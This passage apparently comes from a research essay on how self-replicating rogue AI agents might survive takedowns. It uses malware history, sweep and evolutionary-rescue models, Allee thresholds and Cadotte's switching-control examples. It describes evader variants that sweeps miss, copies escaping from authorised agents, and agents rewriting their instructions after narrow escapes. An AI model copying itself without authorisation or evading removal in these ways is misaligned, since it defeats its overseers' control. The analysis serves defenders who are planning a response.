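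A change in motives is harder to rule out as an explanation for the longer trend. Code Red defaced websites and attacked the White House's site, neither of which brings in money. Conficker's operators used it to sell fake antivirus software, which nearly a million people bought. Emotet's operators sold access to infected machines. Criminals can earn more from a machine the longer they control it, so they had good reason to write longer-lasting malware even if nobody had been removing it.

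Removal may also have selected among criminals and their businesses rather than among their programs. After the booter seizures, some operators rebuilt their sites while others gave up, and the attacks that resumed came from a scattering of smaller services. If police mostly caught careless or conspicuous gangs, malware would become quieter on average without any program changing. This kind of selection would have no equivalent in a rogue AI lineage that ran without human operators.

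The record of takedowns is incomplete as well. *Revisiting Takedowns* (2014), a USENIX session announcement, warned that only a handful of takedowns could be objectively evaluated and judged a success. Researchers rarely study malware that died out after infecting a few machines, and they can't study malware that nobody has noticed. The known cases therefore overstate how often malware survives attempts to remove it, and may understate how well the quietest malware does.

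Selection makes an existing version of the malware more common, while redesign produces a new one, often with several changes at once. To link selection to removal, researchers would also have to show that the selected version did better than others on the same kinds of machine, and that its advantage grew as removal increased.

By that test, most of the changes after takedowns look like redesign. Upatre moved to an entirely new set of addresses five months after the arrests. Emotet's new variants appeared after a gap in which it had few or no running copies, so competition among running copies is unlikely to have produced them.

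Abandoned botnets are a better place to look for selection because nobody is redesigning them. Mohammed and colleagues found five versions of Mozi. No new one appeared during months of sampling, even though the average infection lasted only two days. This is what one would expect of software that copies itself exactly. Selection could still have made one of the five more common, and one did start to spread more widely around August 2025.

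Mohammed and colleagues could not link the increase to any particular event and suspect random fluctuation. But they found the same version spreading quickly in Pakistani networks where infections had jumped. At one internet provider, the number of infected addresses rose from 4 to 1,014. They think somebody had connected old, vulnerable devices there. The version may have become common because it reached those devices first, not because it had any advantage over the other four. Mozi shows that the mix of versions can change without a designer, but there is no evidence here linking the change to removal.

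### Does worm history count against AI replicators?

In October 2024, Rohlf judged self-replication by AI agents extremely unlikely in the short to medium term. He argued that the defences that made worms rarer would also obstruct AI agents, and that developers can isolate agents from other systems. He also thought that no model at the time could find and exploit weaknesses well enough. The experiments of 2026 show that this is no longer true, at least for poorly defended targets, but the other obstacles remain.

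A worm can exploit only the vulnerabilities its developers programmed it to use. The newest one that Mozi exploits dates from 2022, so the botnet depends on old devices staying in use. Guan and colleagues' worm could use newly published flaws, so an AI agent might find another way in after defenders had closed the first. Arrests would also matter less, because convicting a malware author can stop a program from being redesigned, but an agent that edits its own instructions could keep changing without its author. Rohlf expects that the threat of arrest would deter AI agents less easily than it deters people.

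The history is also less reassuring than the decline of fast worms suggests, because Conficker and Mozi lasted for years after their operators had gone, even though they could no longer adapt. They survived on neglected machines, which are poorly suited to running today's AI models. Slammer was 376 bytes long, while Palisade's agents had to move a large model and find a GPU to run it on. GPU servers are expensive, so their owners have more reason to watch for unauthorised use than the owner of an old router does. An AI lineage could currently run on powerful machines that people watch or on neglected devices where it would copy itself very slowly. Better small models would make the neglected devices more useful to it.

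## Can removal wipe out a population before it adapts?

Takedowns can favour one kind of copy over another only if some copies survive. If defenders removed every running copy and nobody restarted the lineage from stored files, the lineage would end, however fast or well hidden its copies had been.

### How thorough must a sweep be?

Suppose a lineage grows at rate r, and every T days defenders carry out a sweep that removes a fraction q of its copies. The lineage multiplies by e^(rT) between sweeps and by 1 − q at each sweep, so its long-run growth rate is

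r + ln(1 − q)/T.

The table applies this to a lineage that doubles every three days.

| Time between sweeps | Growth between sweeps | Share each sweep must remove to shrink the lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.26 times | More than 20.6% |
| 1 week | 5.04 times | More than 80.2% |
| 2 weeks | 25.4 times | More than 96.1% |
| 30 days | 1,024 times | More than 99.9% |

A lineage on GPU servers could be much harder to shrink. If each copy made one attempt an hour to replicate, with the 33 per cent success rate Palisade reported for Qwen3.6-27B, the lineage would grow more than 900-fold a day as long as it had enough vulnerable targets. Even daily sweeps would then have to remove about 99.9 per cent of copies to stop it growing.

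A shrinking lineage can also take a long time to disappear. If weekly sweeps remove 90 per cent of a lineage that doubles every three days, the lineage roughly halves each week. Starting from 100,000 copies, it would take about 17 weeks to fall to one copy. If the first sweep comes after a week, the lineage makes about 810,000 new copies as it shrinks, and any of them might differ in a way that helps it escape.

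Suppose the sweeps miss one variant entirely, and this variant grows as fast as the ordinary copies. The ratio of these evaders to ordinary copies then rises tenfold with each sweep. The next table starts with one evader among a million copies and gives the numbers just after each sweep.

| Sweeps so far | Ordinary copies | Evaders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 254,000 | 25 | 254,000 |
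| 4 | 64,500 | 645 | 65,200 |
| 6 | 16,400 | 16,400 | 32,800 |
| 8 | 4,200 | 416,000 | 420,000 |

The number of copies falls by 97 per cent in the first six weeks of the campaign. By then half of the remaining copies are evaders, and the lineage grows almost 13-fold over the next two weeks.

The evader does not need to copy fast to spread. If it doubled only every six days, its share of the lineage would shrink without sweeps, but with sweeps the ratio of evaders to ordinary copies would rise about 4.5-fold a week. Evaders would make up half the lineage after nine or ten sweeps.

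All this requires evasion to be heritable, unlike the luck of landing on a neglected machine.

### Evolutionary rescue

Biologists call it evolutionary rescue when a population heading for extinction adapts in time to survive. Gomulkiewicz and Holt published a theory of it in 1995. In *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, Orr and Unckless (2014) calculated the chance that a single rare variant rescues a population after a sudden change in the environment.

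In their model, a population of N0 individuals starts to shrink by a fraction d each generation. A share p0 of them already carry a variant that would let them grow by a fraction g per generation, and new mutations produce the variant at a rate u. The population therefore starts with N0p0 carriers and can expect about N0u/d more to arise before it dies out. Most of these carriers leave no lasting descendants, because a rare variant can easily vanish through bad luck. If g is small, each has a chance of about 2g of founding a line that lasts. Putting these together gives

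chance of rescue ≈ 1 − e^(−2gN0(p0 + u/d)).

The first row below uses values from one of Orr and Unckless's simulations, with no carriers at the start. Each later row changes one value.

| Population | Chance of rescue |
|---|---|
| 10,000 individuals, d = 0.0033, g = 0.0067, u = one in a million | 4% |
| 100 times as many individuals | 98% |
| Ten carriers already present | 16% |
| Decline ten times as fast | 0.4% |

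A large population, existing variation and a slow decline all make rescue more likely. Existing carriers contribute more than new mutations when p0 is greater than u/d. A faster decline leaves less time for new variants to arise, but it doesn't affect existing variants unless the extra removal hits them too.

A rogue variant that doubled every three days would have a much better chance of surviving than these slow-growing mutants. Once it could evade defenders, little except crashes and unpaid bills would stop it while it was still rare.

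Large populations are not always safer. *Surviving environmental change* (2022) models a population that can be saved by a variant that was a handicap before the danger came. Selection keeps such a variant very rare in a large population, but in a small one it can become common by chance. Concealment that slowed copying might likewise be rare in a large lineage that nobody had yet hunted.

The evidence for rescue is stronger in medicine than in the wild. *Evolutionary rescue* (2014), a review covering both, calls the importance of evolution in medical settings unequivocal but finds few clear-cut cases in conservation, partly because biologists struggle to show that a change is genetic.

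### What if every copy has the same weakness?

The rescue formula treats each carrier's fate as independent, but copies of the same software can fail together. If a lineage has 1,000 copies and each has a 90 per cent chance of removal, 100 survive on average.

Suppose each of 1,000 rogue copies has a 90 per cent chance of being removed, so that 100 survive on average. If each copy's fate is independent, the chance that none survives is practically zero. If all 1,000 depend on one security flaw, and defenders have a 90 per cent chance of finding it and patching it everywhere, the average is still 100 survivors, but the chance of extinction is 90 per cent. If the lineage consists of ten groups with unrelated flaws, each with the same 90 per cent chance of being patched, the chance of losing all ten is about 35 per cent.

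Copying faster would not protect the uniform lineage. Even with a million copies, it would still face a 90 per cent chance of extinction from the same patch. Sweeps aimed at a shared weakness therefore favour diversity, whether the copies are fast or slow. Speed would help only indirectly, by producing more variants if copying were inexact.

In the rescue formula, a lineage of exact copies with no evaders has p0 and u both equal to zero, so its chance of rescue is zero. Few rogue lineages would fit that description exactly, because some agents can edit their own files or switch to newly published flaws. Some weaknesses, however, could lie in the model itself. If a particular message made one copy shut down, it would probably work on many others with the same weights, whatever their notes contained.

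As Emotet's return showed, wiping out a lineage for good also means dealing with the stored files and the people who hold them.

### Can a lineage become too small to grow?

Defenders might not need to remove every copy if the survivors depend on each other. In 1932, Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. Ecologists say a population has a strong Allee effect if it grows only above some minimum size.

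Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply the idea to agents that work together to take over computers and start more agents. Their equation is

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ].

Here N is the number of agents, τ is the average length of an attempt to add more, and p(N) is the chance that a joint attempt by all N succeeds. A success adds κ new agents for each existing one, and the population loses a share μ of its agents during each attempt. The population grows if p(N) is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if it is smaller. If the agents worked separately, their chance of success would not depend on N, so there would be no minimum size for growth.

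Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance of failure falls slowly as the group grows:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β),

where p_ref is the success rate of a tested group of N_ref agents, and β measures how much collaboration helps. In their example, 16 agents succeed in 10 per cent of attempts, growth requires 20 per cent, and β is 0.035. The threshold is then about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested groups of up to 16 would see only decline, even though 500 of the same agents could grow without limit.

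By the same arithmetic, a population of 1,000 would grow if left alone, but a sweep that removed 54 per cent would leave 460, just below the threshold of 463. The population would then shrink without another sweep. In a crowded population, by contrast, thinning helps the survivors. Steady removal would also help wipe out the population, because it raises the threshold. If μ rose by a quarter, the threshold in this example would rise from 463 to about 2,900.

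These numbers are illustrative, and Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that any current population is near a threshold. They point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover teams of at most 16 agents.

The model also assumes that μ is the same at every population size, though Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that a larger population might be easier to detect. If losses rose steeply enough with size, growth could stop again at some higher number, or never begin. The mix of agents stays fixed too, so the population in the model cannot evolve. In a real population, copies that hid by avoiding contact with each other might lose the benefits of collaboration, so hiding could make a small lineage less able to recover.

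### Controls that work separately but fail together

A threshold gives defenders an advantage, but *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proves that a population can grow even when it should shrink according to every test. Three of the paper's examples apply directly to takedowns.

In the simplest case, a rogue population persists because new copies keep escaping from an authorised one. Suppose each rogue copy leaves only half a successor on average, so every rogue lineage eventually dies out. If 100 new copies escape in each generation, the rogue population still settles at about 200. If the number of escapes grows by 10 per cent a generation, the rogue population eventually grows at that rate too. It could persist this way without adapting at all, since the newcomers' ancestors have never faced takedowns. But each escape is also another chance for a better evader to appear. Cadotte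 cites a disease model in which repeated introductions eventually produce a strain that can spread by itself.

Another example concerns defenders who switch between two controls. In an invented software version, copies live on office machines or rented servers. Under control A, only the office copies can reproduce, and each leaves two successors on rented servers. Under control B, only the server copies can reproduce, and each leaves two successors on office machines. Parents last one generation. If defenders keep either control in place, the lineage dies out within two generations. If they alternate, starting with A when all the copies are on office machines, every generation is where the next control lets it reproduce. The population then doubles each generation, so one copy has about a trillion descendants after 40 generations.

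Real controls would rarely combine so badly. When Cadotte let each type of copy leave a few successors under both controls, the population ended larger than it began under four of 20 random schedules. For that version, Cadotte also proves that the population always declines in the long run if each control stays in place for at least two generations before a switch. Defenders who change tactics to stop a lineage from adapting would need to check the whole sequence, because testing each tactic alone could miss growth caused by switching between them.

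Selection can also push a population past a safety limit even if no agent changes its behaviour. Cadotte imagines nine careful agents, each with a 1 per cent chance of producing an unauthorised copy, and one risky agent with a 51 per cent chance. The average is 6 per cent, below a limit of 11 per cent. But each risky agent leaves two successors like itself per generation, while each careful agent leaves one. The average therefore rises to 10.1 per cent after one generation and 16.4 per cent after two.

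A defence can cause this shift by suppressing only the careful agents. Suppose it halves their reproduction while each risky agent still replaces itself. If no other agents take the chances to reproduce that careful agents lose, the expected number of unauthorised copies over eight generations falls slightly, from 4.8 to about 4.3, even though risky agents make up a growing share of the population. If risky agents take those chances, keeping the total at ten per generation, the expected number rises to about 22.

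### Should defenders hit hard or contain?

Doctors face a similar problem when a drug kills susceptible cells and leaves resistant ones with more room. *Therapy's Shadow* (2013), a history of resistance to chemotherapy, describes an influential 1964 article by Skipper and colleagues. They held that successful treatment must kill every cancer cell. Treatment could fail because some cells survived or because resistant ones emerged. Luria and Delbrück had found in 1943 that bacteria could become resistant to a virus before they encountered it.

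In 2011 Read, Day and Huijben challenged the assumption that aggressive drug treatment is the best way to prevent resistance. In *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?* (2016), Day and Read model the trade-off. A high dose leaves fewer microbes that could mutate into resistant forms, but it also removes the competitors that hold back existing resistant microbes. In their models, resistance typically emerges most readily at intermediate doses, so a moderate dose can be worse than either a high or a low one.

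Hansen, Woods and Read (2017), in *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, found conditions in which containing a tumour or infection works better than trying to eliminate it. Containment can more than double the time before treatment fails, even if resistance has no drawbacks for the cells that have it. Kuosmanen, Cairns and colleagues (2021), in *Drug-induced resistance evolution necessitates less aggressive treatment*, found that when the drug itself makes cells mutate more, an intermediate dose gives the highest chance of a cure. The best dose therefore depends on where the resistance comes from.

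Oncologists have tested containment in patients, calling it adaptive therapy. In a small early trial for advanced prostate cancer, doctors paused a drug once a blood marker of the tumour had fallen by half, and resumed it when the marker returned to its starting level. The patients went longer than usual before their cancer progressed. But the doctors had not randomly assigned patients to adaptive therapy or the usual treatment, so the trial is weak evidence that pausing the drug caused the delay.

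Trying to remove every copy seems to suit a young rogue lineage better than containment does. Containment relies on ordinary copies to hold evaders back, which works only if the two compete for something scarce. Suppose copies attack machines at random. If 1 per cent of vulnerable machines are occupied, removing every ordinary copy raises an evader's success rate by only about 1 per cent. If 90 per cent are occupied, almost all by ordinary copies, the rate rises nearly tenfold. Early on, when few machines are occupied, leaving ordinary copies alone would do little to restrain evaders and would give the lineage more chances to produce new ones.

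The case for containment would be stronger against an old lineage that had filled most of its machines and already included evaders. Even then, defenders can patch each machine as they clean it, an option doctors mostly lack. A doctor may also accept a stable tumour for the sake of the patient, but a stable population of rogue agents might go on stealing or attacking other systems.

The strongest medical argument for restraint may be that drugs that cause mutations can speed up resistance. Similarly, repeated partial takedowns could speed up adaptation if agents rewrote their instructions after each narrow escape. That would be a reason to prepare quietly and remove as many copies as possible at once, before any could learn from the attempt.

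### What would a global response cost?

If a lineage has spread around the world, removing nearly all of it at once could be extremely destructive. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, assesses three emergency measures that the United States might be able to take alone. It considers only an AI that poses an imminent, catastrophic threat, and leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre.

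The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that could destroy electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Buildings would shield many computers, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike. The pulses could also wreck the power grid that people would need in order to respond. For the lineage, this would be correlated removal on a huge scale, but copies in well-shielded buildings with their own power might survive.

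Shutting down the internet would slow copying and make it harder for agents to coordinate, but it would not remove the copies already running. One method is to disable the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of those organisations have headquarters in the United States. But other servers keep local records that could work for about a day, and a capable agent could use numerical addresses directly. Another method is to halt the routing of traffic between networks, which would require control of nearly all the largest network operators, most of them probably outside the United States. Physically cutting connections would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, and satellite and private links would remain. Any of these methods would also disrupt banking, emergency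 services and efforts to remove the AI.

The third measure is to release other AI programs against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would crowd it by copying themselves and using up computing power it needs. "Hunter/killer" AI would find rogue copies and delete them. Vermeer considers such tools more promising than the other two measures, but highly speculative. A hunter might need so much independence to defeat a rogue AI that people could lose control of it as well. Its clear advantage would be that its makers could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power.

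Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be a reliable solution, and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning with other countries before a crisis. In another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. They also found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Time spent deciding could make removal harder, since a lineage that doubles every three days would grow from ten copies to about 10,000 in a month.
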